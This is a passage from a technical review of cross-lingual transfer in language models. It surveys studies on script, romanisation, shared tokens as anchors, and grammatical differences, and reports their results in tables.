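Converting the romanised text to native script removed almost all of the gap, so the models could do the task and knew the languages well enough. Conversion probably also tidied up the spelling, so not all of the improvement is due to script. The models typically erred by being too cautious. On average, four of the best models judged that 25.2% of the romanised non-emergencies gave too little information, compared with 12.8% of those in native script.

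*The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and three other models on Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, all written in Latin letters. All four models scored highest on Hindi, with an average similarity to the reference texts of 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for Kannada. The ranking of the three languages matches the amount of romanised text publicly available in each. But the models may be better at Hindi in any script, so this is weaker evidence about exposure to romanised text than *MuRIL*'s comparison.

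### Does the model separate script from meaning?

If a model can use a skill in either script, some of its internal processing is presumably the same for both. Karne tested this with 30 Serbian sentences and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one.

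The same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. Rewording a sentence within one script gave 0.54, so changing the wording affected the features slightly more than changing the alphabet. The difference between matching and unrelated sentences grew with model size, from about 0.08 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.44 in the largest. Serbian is a favourable case because both scripts are common in everyday use. Even so, Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that automatically written descriptions of the features failed more often on Cyrillic than on Latin text, which may reflect how much of each script the model was trained on.

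Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seemed to find the opposite in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They identified the units in a model that respond mainly to one language, and compared those found with native text to those found with romanised text. The overlap was usually below 0.3, even in larger models that could translate the romanised text well. But Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only the most language-specific units, which are the most likely to depend on spelling. Both results could hold if some units respond to the written form and others handle much of the meaning. In Verma and colleagues' data, the units that responded to both forms carried more information about grammar and language family than the rest.

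Experiments on how models produce text also suggest that they handle script partly separately from the words themselves. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used a method that shows which token a model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. When Llama-2 translated "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanised word "darwaza" appeared in the later layers before the Devanagari did. The study didn't find this for Chinese. Gurgurov and colleagues changed the script directly, using a version of Llama-3 with 1,024 attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. They copied the activity of five heads from a Devanagari prompt into a run on a romanised one. When they did this throughout the answer, the model switched to Devanagari every time.

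### Facts depend on script more than reasoning does

Bajpai and colleagues measured how much a change of script lowers performance on an ordinary test for twenty models from 2024 to 2026. They used the HAT score, which estimates how much of its source-language pass rate a model keeps in the target languages, and calculated it separately for target languages that share the source language's script and for those that don't.

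| Test | Same script | Different script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts (ECLeKTic) | 79.1 | 61.7 | +17.4 ± 7.4 |
| School mathematics (MGSMv2) | 89.6 | 89.1 | +0.5 ± 2.9 |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 79.0 | 80.9 | −1.9 ± 1.4 |

The models lost 17 points on facts when the script was different, and essentially none on the other two tests. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that the first test requires a model to recall a fact and match a name with its form in another language, while the others require only reasoning with concepts. Suppose a model learned about the Serbian monastery Студеница from a Cyrillic page and is then asked about it in Hindi. It has to work out which place the Devanagari spelling refers to before it can use what it knows. In a problem about children sharing apples, the spelling of their names doesn't affect the answer.

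The newest models transfer almost perfectly on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a script effect to appear. There was more room on MMLU-ProX-Lite, so the null result there is more informative. The source language in both tests is English, so the same-script group contains every language written in Latin letters, including some with relatively little text, such as Swahili in the mathematics test. Weak results in those languages could hide a small drop in performance from changing script.

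*ECLeKTic* (2025) provides further evidence that the difficulty is in retrieving the fact. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the relevant text in another language, it answered 94.3% of the questions correctly. Shared script also seemed to matter more than shared ancestry. Indonesian is unrelated to the other Latin-script languages in the test, but facts transferred between Indonesian and those languages as easily as they did among the others. Script can't be the only factor, because transfer from Hindi to other languages averaged 78.6 and transfer into Hindi only 59.6, even though the script changes in both directions.

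In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) separated the effect of script from related factors by fitting a formula to five models' answers on ECLeKTic and a similar test. The formula accounted for the model, the source language, and how well the model reads the language of the question. A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on one test and 13.3 on the other. After they accounted for script, belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.

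They then tested the explanation about names by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 on the rest, shrinking the gap between the two from about 6.5 points to 5.0. Matching names is therefore part of the problem, but a model given the right name can apparently still fail to retrieve the fact.

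### What this does to premise 2

Premise 2 is that differences between languages block surface shortcuts. A new script blocks the simplest one, recognising the same tokens in both languages. But the twenty models' reasoning scores didn't drop when the script changed, which suggests that they hadn't relied heavily on that shortcut. A change of script therefore seems to make reasoning tests hardly any harder, and a success in Thai may be only slightly better evidence of composition than a success in German. Other shortcuts, such as the negation pattern in natural language inference, work across scripts and could help models in both languages.

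A different script does make facts harder to recall, but the merging experiments require little recall. Their question-answering task supplies a passage that contains the answer, and none of the other four tasks asks for an obscure fact from memory. mT5 is much weaker than the models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, so it may depend on script more than they do. However, it was pretrained on all five languages in their usual scripts, so its situation is more like multilingual BERT's with Hindi and Urdu than with Uyghur. A loss of six to eight points, as with Hindi and Urdu, would be far too small to explain the multitask model's drop of almost 50 points between training pairs and held-out ones.

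## Vocabulary: do languages need words in common?

A change of script removes most shared tokens but rarely all of them. A Thai news article, for example, usually contains dates, prices and a few English names, which a tokenizer may turn into the same tokens as in English text. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether a model needs shared tokens to transfer a skill to another language.

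### How a shared word could connect two languages

Suppose a model learns to fill gaps in English and German text. "Paris" is the same token in both languages, so the model has one embedding for it. The word often appears near "capital" in English and near "Hauptstadt" in German, which encourages the model to represent those two words similarly during training. The representations of words that appear near them may then become more similar too. Pires and colleagues proposed that this effect spreads from word to word until the model represents both languages in much the same way. This is called the anchor hypothesis, and shared tokens like "Paris" are called anchor points. Numerals, loanwords and cognates (related words with a similar form and meaning, such as "winter" in English and Dutch) can also be anchor points.

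False friends are words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning, such as the Dutch word "brand", which means "fire". If the model has one embedding for both meanings, it might connect words with unrelated meanings. Many shared tokens are also just word fragments that happen to occur in both languages.

Shared tokens also allow the copying shortcut described earlier, which requires no connection between the languages. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (Li and Murray, 2023) reports that about half the answers in one multilingual question-answering test consist mainly of numbers, such as dates. When Pires and colleagues trained a BERT model on English alone to find names, its success in other languages depended directly on how many tokens those languages shared with English, and it scored close to zero in other scripts. The model had not been trained on the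 other languages, so it could not connect them with English and could only recognise familiar tokens.

### The case against anchors

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested whether transfer needs shared words by making an artificial English. They added a large constant to each character's numeric code, so the text kept its grammar and meaning but shared no characters with any other language. They then pretrained BERT models on two languages at a time, fine-tuned them on natural language inference in English or artificial English, and tested them in the other language, where guessing would get 33% right.

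| Test language | Trained in English | Trained in artificial English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |

Removing every shared word lowered accuracy on inference by at most 1.4 points. On finding names, scores rose slightly for Spanish and Hindi and fell by 2.9 points for Russian. K and colleagues concluded that overlap plays a negligible role. Real sentences did matter, however. When the researchers replaced the target-language text with random words, drawn according to their frequency in that language, accuracy on inference fell to between 34% and 36%.

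Another of their tests shows that transfer without shared tokens need not involve much understanding. The model trained in artificial English scored 70.9% when both sentences of an inference question were in Spanish, but only 57.9% when the first was in artificial English and the second in Spanish. K and colleagues suggest that BERT may decide by matching words in one sentence to words in the other. This shortcut could work as well within Spanish as within English.

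Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, went further by not training on the two languages together at all. Their method has four steps:

1. Pretrain BERT on English only.
2. Freeze the whole network except the token embeddings, and learn new embeddings for a second language from plain text in that language.
3. Put the English embeddings back and fine-tune the network on an English task, leaving those embeddings unchanged.
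4. Swap in the second language's embeddings and test.

Across 15 languages, including English, this model averaged 67.8% on inference. Learning separate information about word positions for each language, and adding random noise during fine-tuning, raised the average to 70.0%. Models pretrained on English and one other language together averaged 71.1% with separate vocabularies and 70.4% with a shared one. The researchers worried that a model might solve inference word by word, so they also built a question-answering test in which it has to find the answer in a passage. On this test, the basic method averaged 61.1 F1, a version with small trainable layers for each language reached 66.8, and the jointly pretrained models with separate vocabularies averaged 67.0.

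Separate vocabularies may have done better because each language had 32,000 tokens to itself instead of sharing 32,000 with English. But a better vocabulary can make a model better at a language without improving transfer. Von Rad and colleagues pretrained 39 models, varying how much of the vocabulary each language received. They measured transfer by comparing models trained on one language with models trained on two, testing how well each predicted text in the same language. When a language had a larger share of the vocabulary, the model's earlier layers generally represented its sentences and their English translations more similarly. But the average benefit from adding a second language hardly changed, staying within half a percentage point of the overall average.

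### Removing overlap by renumbering tokens

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, using 24 models that generate text from left to right, as most current language models do. Each model has 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings. For each of six languages, the researchers pretrained four models on that language and English, varying only which tokens the two languages shared.

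They controlled this by renumbering. If the tokenizer has N tokens, numbered from 0 to N − 1, then every token in the second language that they don't want to share gets a new number:

new number = old number + N

With 250,000 tokens, for example, "Batman" might be number 40,000 in English text and 290,000 in Spanish text. To the model these are two unrelated entries, each with its own embedding. The tokenizer still splits the text in the same places, and each token occurs as often as before, so only the sharing changes. (*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses the same method to study the transfer of a grammatical rule.)

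In one setting the languages share every token that occurs in both, and in another they share none. For the two settings in between, Kallini and colleagues used an existing multilingual model to rank the overlapping tokens by how similar their meanings were in the two languages. They then shared only tokens from the top of the ranking or only the same number from the bottom. After fine-tuning on English inference, the models had these accuracies in the second language:

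| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Different meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, accuracy outside English fell close to the 33% expected from guessing, except in Spanish and, to a lesser extent, Turkish. The models had still learned the task, scoring between 75.7% and 78.1% in English. In question answering, the F1 score also fell, from 52.8 to 7.5 in Spanish and from 29.6 to 6.1 in Arabic.

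### Why meaning matters more for distant languages

For Spanish and German, sharing only tokens with different meanings worked about as well on inference as sharing only those with similar meanings. For Arabic, the score was almost 12 points lower when the shared tokens had different meanings. The amount of sharing doesn't explain the gap, since tokens with similar meanings made up 9.9% of the Arabic pretraining text and those with different meanings 8.2%.

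Kallini and colleagues think the surrounding text explains the difference. English and Spanish sentences resemble each other in many ways, so a model can use other evidence to match words despite a misleading token. Arabic and Chinese provide less of this evidence. When the two languages shared only tokens with different meanings, these models represented those tokens as more alike across the languages than tokens whose meanings matched. The useful shared tokens in Chinese and Arabic are often English words that appear within other text.

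The Turkish results fit this explanation less well. The model did better with either kind of partial sharing than with all tokens shared, even when it shared only those with different meanings. So false friends are unlikely to be the main problem there. Each score comes from a single pretrained model, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

False friends caused no measurable harm in a more direct test. For *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues trained Dutch-English models and measured how easily they predicted particular words. Sharing an embedding between the languages made both cognates and false friends easier to predict than comparable words that exist in only one language. They attribute this mainly to frequency, because a shared embedding gets training examples from both languages. However, easier word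 prediction doesn't show that a skill has transferred, and the result may not hold for languages less closely related than Dutch and English.

The Arabic results also show that anchors do more than let a model recognise familiar tokens in the test. When the languages shared only tokens with similar meanings, about 10% of the tokens in the Arabic inference test were also in the English vocabulary, compared with 61% under full sharing. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so the model must have connected many words that the languages did not share, as the anchor hypothesis predicts.

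### Why do the studies disagree?

K and colleagues lost 1.4 points in Spanish by removing all shared words, and Kallini and colleagues lost 32. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | K and colleagues | Kallini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining task | Fill gaps using the text on both sides | Predict the next token from the text before it |
| Layers | 12 | 12 |
| Text | Wikipedia, up to 1 GB per language | 6.6 billion tokens of translated sentences |
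| Training steps | 2 million | 100,000 |
| Word positions | A learned embedding for each position | A fixed rule for the distance between tokens |

The number of layers is the same, and the choice of text should have favoured Kallini and colleagues. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) found that small BERT models connected English to an artificial copy of it much better when the training texts were translations of each other.

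The same study points to a more promising explanation. BERT models "without overlap" still had anchors, meaning inputs that were the same in both languages. BERT's special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text, are normally the same in every language. One of them, the mask, stands for a hidden word and replaces about 12% of all tokens. BERT also replaces a few words with random ones, sometimes from the other language, and uses the same position embeddings for both languages.

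Dufter and Schütze removed these connections and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the model matched words and sentences to their translations. The original model scored 0.70. Giving each language its own position embeddings lowered the score to 0.30, while removing either of the other connections alone made little difference. Removing all three lowered it to 0.12. They then repeated the experiment with real languages. Inference accuracy fell from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi, but only from 75% to 74% in English. This pattern is much like the collapse that Kallini and colleagues found.

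Kallini and colleagues' models have no masks, random replacements or learned position embeddings, so their no-overlap setting may have removed anchors that the earlier experiments left in place. This is conjecture, because none of these studies changed only the pretraining task.

The length of training could also matter. Dufter and Schütze found that the connection between languages forms late, after the model has nearly stopped improving at its training task. Kallini and colleagues leave open whether their models would eventually have connected their languages. However, without shared tokens, the similarity between matching words changed little from step 20,000 to step 100,000, so there was no sign that a connection was forming.

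Other models trained to predict the next token also do poorly without shared tokens. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained a model on two copies of English with separate token numbers. When each copy supplied half the text, the model predicted text worse than a model trained on only one of the halves. Transfer improved when one copy supplied 90% of the text. Language imbalance doesn't explain the disagreement between K and colleagues and Kallini and colleagues, since both used roughly equal amounts of the two languages in most pairs. But the improvement suggests that a dominant language can partly make up for a lack of shared tokens.

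Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found that a larger model doesn't solve the problem for facts. They added invented facts to two copies of English, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They then measured how much reading a fact in one copy helped the model recall it in the other, where 100% means as much as reading it in the same copy. With separate tokens, the result was about zero, even for a model with seven billion parameters. When they made the model share a fifth of each pair of matching embeddings, it rose to 8.6%, and when they made it share half, to 82.7%. For English and Arabic, replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary raised it from 0.9% to 12.6%. These experiments concern facts, so they don't show that skills such as inference would behave in the same way. (*Happiness is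 Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025), a study of transliteration, also notes that findings on overlap conflict.)

A model that trains on two languages at once can develop largely separate ways of processing them. Artetxe and colleagues' method may avoid this problem because it freezes the network. Only the embeddings can change, so the second language has to use the processing that the network learned for English.

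The evidence on extra anchors is more consistent. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Wu, Conneau and colleagues found, like K and colleagues, that BERT-style models lost only about a point on inference without shared words. They then created more anchors by replacing some words in the pretraining text with dictionary translations, which raised accuracy by 0.4 points in French and 3.8 in Chinese. Anchors seem to help more when the languages are very different, even where they are not essential.

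### What anchors mean for the argument

Kallini and colleagues' Spanish model without shared tokens had learned inference in English, and half of its pretraining text was Spanish. It presumably had both parts that premise 1 requires, the skill and the language, yet it got only 42.7% of the Spanish questions right. Learning the parts separately was not enough, because the model also needed a connection between them.

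This also weakens an assumption behind the earlier graph of tasks and languages, in which gap-filling joined all the languages. If English and Spanish share no tokens, predicting English text and predicting Spanish text may be separate tasks for the network, in which case the graph has no path between them.

Where transfer depends on anchors, success therefore depends on which words the languages share and how often those words appear in pretraining, as well as on recombining abstract parts. The Arabic results suggest that a few anchors can help a model connect many other words, and the model may still use a skill in the new language much as premise 1 describes. But two languages that a model knows equally well could give very different scores just because one has better anchors.

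Premise 2 needs a similar qualification, because vocabulary differences can remove the connections a model needs for genuine transfer as well as the shortcuts. A test with fewer shared words is therefore harder, but not necessarily better evidence about composition.

mT5, the model in the merging experiments, was pretrained on languages that share numerals and many names, and it learned by filling gaps, as BERT did. It probably had anchors of both kinds. Tam and colleagues did not vary the overlap, though, so a low score on a held-out pair in Thai could reflect a weak connection between Thai and the other languages rather than an inability to combine what the model had learned.

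## Grammar: word order, agreement and new sentence structures

A model that has connected the English word "dog" with its Japanese and Turkish equivalents still has to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. Languages mark this in different ways, and a skill learned from English examples may depend on how English marks it.

### One sentence in English, Japanese and Turkish

| Language | Sentence | Word by word |
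|---|---|---|
| English | The dog chased the cat. | the dog / chased / the cat |
| Japanese | Inu ga neko o oikaketa. | dog / (subject) / cat / (object) / chased |
| Turkish | Köpek kediyi kovaladı. | dog / cat + (object) / chased |

In "The dog chased the cat", English readers know that the dog did the chasing because "dog" comes before the verb. Swapping the nouns reverses the roles. Japanese puts a small word after each noun to show its role, and Turkish adds an ending to the object, so speakers of both languages can move the nouns around. "Kediyi köpek kovaladı" mentions the cat first, but the dog is still chasing it. To reverse the roles, a Turkish speaker changes the endings, as in "Kedi köpeği kovaladı" ("The cat chased the dog").

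Suppose a model learns question answering in English, from questions like "Who chased the cat?" It could learn to answer with the noun just before the verb. In the Japanese and Turkish sentences above, that noun is the cat, so the shortcut fails, as premise 2 requires. But the model could instead learn to pick whichever animal the question doesn't mention, which works in all three languages and needs no grammar.

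Word endings also affect natural language inference. A model may classify one sentence as following from another because they contain the same words. In English, this shortcut gives the wrong result that "The cat chased the dog" follows from "The dog chased the cat". In Turkish, both nouns change form when they swap roles, so fewer whole words match and a model is less likely to use the shortcut.

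Sometimes a sentence marks the information a task needs only with a word ending, or omits it. In the Turkish sentence "Kediyi kovaladım" ("I chased the cat"), only the final "-m" marks the chaser. The Japanese sentence "Neko o oikaketa" leaves the chaser out, and readers have to infer who it was from the context. If a model answers questions by copying a phrase from the passage, neither sentence gives it a suitable phrase for who chased the cat.

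Turkish words can also carry several endings at once. "Evlerimizden" means "from our houses" and consists of "house", a plural, "our" and "from". In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) tested composition within such words by giving models a root and a list of endings, not necessarily in order, and asking for the finished word. In Turkish, GPT-4 scored 43 points below native speakers with real roots and 51 points below them with invented ones. Its accuracy fell almost to zero as the number of endings grew. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment shows that a model can also fail a held-out pair because it cannot assemble the words from their parts, even if it has the skill and knows the vocabulary.

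### Changing the word order and nothing else

Real languages differ in many ways at once, so *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) uses altered versions of English, each changed in one respect. In some, a program rearranged noun phrases and verb phrases to match the word order of French or Japanese. In others, it reversed each sentence or shuffled the words at random. Other versions kept the word order but scrambled the model's token embeddings or replaced them with new random ones.

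The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models, including RoBERTa, an English relative of BERT, on altered versions of a set of language-understanding tasks. French or Japanese word order lowered scores only slightly. Reversed and random order lowered them more, but the losses were smaller when the models were first pretrained further on 15 million tokens of the altered English. Disrupting the embeddings lowered scores much more, and the same amount of extra pretraining did not repair the damage.

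This seems to conflict with K and colleagues' finding that removing all shared words barely affected transfer. But K and colleagues pretrained their models on both languages from the start, whereas Wu and colleagues gave theirs less than half a per cent of RoBERTa's original pretraining to learn the new words. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a language added to a model late than to the languages mT5 was pretrained on.

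*Oolong* also doesn't show that word order is unimportant for held-out pairs. Its models trained on labelled examples of each task in the new word order, but a model tested on a held-out pair gets no such examples. Some tasks also need little grammar. One asks whether a film review is positive, and a word like "tedious" reveals the answer wherever it appears in the sentence.

### How much grammar matters depends on the task

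In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve compared three tasks across 263 real languages: part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (marking which words depend on which) and sorting sentences by topic. They trained models on one language at a time and tested them on all the others available for each task.

They measured grammatical similarity as the share of known features on which two languages match, such as whether the verb comes before the object. If 70 of 100 known features match, the similarity is 0.7. They also measured other kinds of similarity, such as related vocabulary and shared characters. For each test language, they then correlated each kind of similarity with the results from different training languages. The table gives the best predictor for each task, with correlations averaged over the test languages.

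| Task | Best predictor of transfer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Grammatical similarity | 0.57 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Grammatical similarity | 0.37 |
| Topics, from short letter sequences | Shared three-letter sequences | 0.65 |
| Topics, from romanised letter sequences | Similar basic vocabulary | 0.61 |
| Topics, from multilingual BERT's representations | Shared characters | 0.27 |

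Grammar matters most for parsing, as expected for a task that analyses grammar. With multilingual BERT, topic classification accuracy depended on whether pretraining had covered the languages, and no kind of similarity between them predicted it well. Accuracy averaged 68.3% when pretraining had covered both the training and test languages, 46.5% when it had covered only the test language, and 33.2% when it had covered neither.

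The tasks in the merging grid probably depend on grammar less than parsing does and more than topic classification does. A model can summarise a news story fairly well from its key words, but to answer many questions it has to know who did what. The grid could also provide a rough test of word order, which nobody has reported. One copy of mT5 learned to summarise in Thai, which usually puts the verb between the subject and the object, as English does. Korean puts the verb last. If word order were the main obstacle, summarising should transfer better from Thai to English than to Korean. We can't tell from Tam and colleagues' averages whether it did.

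It is harder still to say which parts of grammar matter. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) predicts transfer from databases of grammatical features, and finds that the useful information is spread across many overlapping features. This is partly because some features tend to occur together. For example, languages that put the verb last also tend to put words like "in" and "from" after the noun. Researchers can separate such features by using artificial languages. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) combines the six possible orders of subject, verb and object with five two-way choices about other phrases, which makes 192 word-order systems. The same sentence can then appear in nearly English or nearly Japanese order with its underlying structure unchanged.

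### Does a model reuse one agreement rule?

In many languages the verb must agree with its subject, as in "the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are". A model could learn a separate rule for each language or reuse one mechanism for several. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests these possibilities by changing a model's internal activity while it processes text.

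Let b be the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some point in "the man near the cabinet", and s its activity at the same point in "the men near the cabinet". The researchers searched for a direction a, of length one, such that changing b only along that direction makes the model switch from "is" to "are":

b_new = b + (s·a − b·a) a

The values s·a and b·a measure how far the two activities extend in that direction. The formula replaces b·a with s·a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If a direction found with English sentences also makes the model switch from "è" to "sono" in Italian, the two languages share at least part of the mechanism.

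In four models of up to 3.4 billion parameters, directions found in one language affected sentences in other languages far more than they affected unrelated control sentences. The same was true of two other constructions, including the choice between "he" and "she". The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Language family predicted it less well, since unrelated languages can have similar grammar and related ones can differ.

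A link between grammatical distance and poor transfer can be misleading, though, if a model is worse at some of the languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect agreement errors from a model's internal activity in seventeen languages. The greater the grammatical distance between two languages, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other (a correlation of −0.66). But classifiers for the more unusual languages also did badly in their own language, and four did no better than chance, so those four had nothing to transfer. In a restricted set of languages, the data no longer ruled out a correlation of zero. This was less of a problem for Boguraev and colleagues because they trained only on sentences that the models handled correctly.

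Newer models handle agreement well in languages with plenty of text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests agreement in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows average scores for the largest model in each of six families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

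| Amount of web text | Languages | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| Less than that | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

Agreement is therefore a minor obstacle in about 45 of these languages. In the others, the models may lack one of the two parts they have to combine under premise 1. Post-training also lowers the scores by about three to four points, perhaps partly because the models then process the sentences inside a chat format. If fine-tuning on a task does similar damage, a held-out score could drop because the model has lost some of its grammar, even if it can still combine the task with the language.

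A model can also learn a rule without being able to use it in a task. When Chen and Jumelet asked the models directly which sentence was correct, the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without post-training fell from 80.9% to 54.5%, although the sentences tested the same knowledge. The score of Gemma 4, a newer and larger model, fell by only about one percentage point.

### A rule learned in one language and tested in another

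Existing models have usually been trained on many examples of agreement in every language they are tested on. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues controlled which language supplied the evidence for the rule. Their design comes closer than most to the situation in premise 1, where the rule comes from one language and the words from another.

A learner that has read only simple sentences such as "Dogs play the cello" could conclude that the verb agrees with its subject, or that it agrees with the nearest noun (the linear rule). The first rule is called hierarchical because finding the subject depends on how phrases fit inside one another. The two rules produce different verb forms only in sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where the linear rule would produce "plays".

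The researchers sorted Wikipedia sentences into two sets. Ambiguous sentences fitted both rules because they had no noun between subject and verb and no clause inside another clause. Informative sentences had both an intervening noun and an embedded clause, and supported the hierarchical rule. For each first language, the researchers trained one group of small GPT-2 models on an equal mixture of the two sets and another group on ambiguous sentences alone. They then trained all the models on ambiguous English, so any advantage for the models trained on the mixture had to come from the informative sentences in the first language.

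The test, CLAMS, has 50,400 pairs of English sentences generated from templates. In each pair, the model has to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. These are the accuracies, averaged over three training runs. For the last column, the researchers renumbered the English tokens in the second stage, as Kallini and colleagues had done, so that the two languages shared no tokens.

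| First language | Ambiguous only | With informative sentences | Gain | Gain with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04 | 61.49 | +5.45 | +0.79 |
| German | 52.83 | 54.52 | +1.68 | +0.77 |
| Russian | 51.07 | 52.11 | +1.04 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.24 | 51.77 | +0.53 | −0.26 |

The most striking result is in the English row, where almost all of the gain disappeared when the second "language" had new token numbers. Its grammar was still exactly the same as the first's, so identical grammar wasn't enough for the model to reuse the rule.

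Sharing 1,000 tokens restored the gain, to 5.76 points for transfer from English and 2.69 for transfer from German. Though few, these tokens are so common that they covered about 50% to 60% of the English training text.

The differences between the foreign languages are less certain. With all tokens shared, the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero for English and, narrowly, for German, but not for Russian or Japanese. Sharing tokens clearly helps for English and when all four languages are analysed together, but it may make no difference for German, Russian or Japanese taken separately. On a second test, with only 130 pairs made from natural sentences, English gained 8.53 points and German lost 2.54, but only the English result was clear.

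Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the gains get smaller as the first language becomes less like English. For Japanese, a simpler explanation is that verbs don't change to match a singular or plural subject, so a model can learn almost nothing about this rule from Japanese text. A gain near zero may then mean that the model had no rule to transfer, and is weak evidence about whether it could have transferred one.

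The models had also barely learned the rule, reaching only 61.5% even when both languages were English and shared all tokens. They had about 135 million parameters and trained on 50 million tokens per stage, which they read eight times. In the second stage, the researchers froze every layer of the network to isolate what came from the first language, so the models could adapt to English mainly by changing their embeddings. They caution that the results may not apply to ordinary multilingual training, which adjusts the whole network on all the languages together. Freezing doesn't always prevent transfer, however. Artetxe and colleagues also froze the network and gave the languages separate vocabularies, and their models still transferred inference to new languages.

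### New sentence structures in a new language

A held-out pair usually has familiar kinds of sentence in a new language. *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata* (Cui, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that can change the sentence structure and the language together. The test, MCWQ, is based on CFQ, an English dataset in which a model turns questions into database queries. MCWQ has 124,187 questions, mostly about films, such as "Did Lohengrin's male actor marry Margarete Joswig", and the model has to write queries for Wikidata, a public database. Google's translation system translated the questions into Hebrew, Kannada (a language of southern India) and Chinese, and the correct query is the same in every language.

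To test new structures, the researchers reused CFQ's way of dividing questions between training and test, which keeps the words and rules (the "atoms") similar but makes their combinations (the "compounds") as different as possible. One compound is a possessive ("Lohengrin's male actor") used as the subject of "marry". Keysers and colleagues measured the difference, or divergence, as

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

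where p is a compound's share of all the compounds in training, q is its share in the test, and Σ means adding up over all compounds. D is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when training and test have no compounds in common.

For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often. Suppose a single compound makes up the whole test. If it never occurs in training, D is 1. If it makes up 1% of training, D falls to 1 − 0.01^0.1, or about 0.37. For atoms, α is 0.5, which gives training and test equal weight.

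Cui and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on English questions only, then tested it in all four languages. The table gives the percentage of queries that the smaller of their two mT5 models got exactly right. In the random split, most test structures also occur in training. The other row averages three splits with maximum compound divergence.

| Split | English | Hebrew | Kannada | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
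| Random | 98.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| New structures | 38.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

They concluded that compositional generalisation across languages fails. But transfer failed almost as completely on the random split, so new structures can't be the main reason. The other languages weren't too hard either, because copies of the model trained in Hebrew, Kannada or Chinese got between 29% and 36% of the new structures right when tested in the same language. Because the zero-shot scores are so close to zero, the experiment can't show whether a new structure makes a new language harder.

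### Better translations and a different model

Wang and Hershcovich (2023), in *On Evaluating Multilingual Compositional Generalization with Translated Datasets*, suspected that the translations were part of the problem. Google's translation system split up "executive produce" in Chinese and turned "a prequel of a prequel" into just "a prequel" in Japanese. With errors like these, even a model that parses the translated question correctly will produce a query that doesn't match the expected one.

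They replaced the machine translations with a set of rules. A program analyses the English sentence, rearranges its parts and looks up each word in a dictionary. One rule, for example, turns the English order of verb and object into the Japanese order of object and verb:

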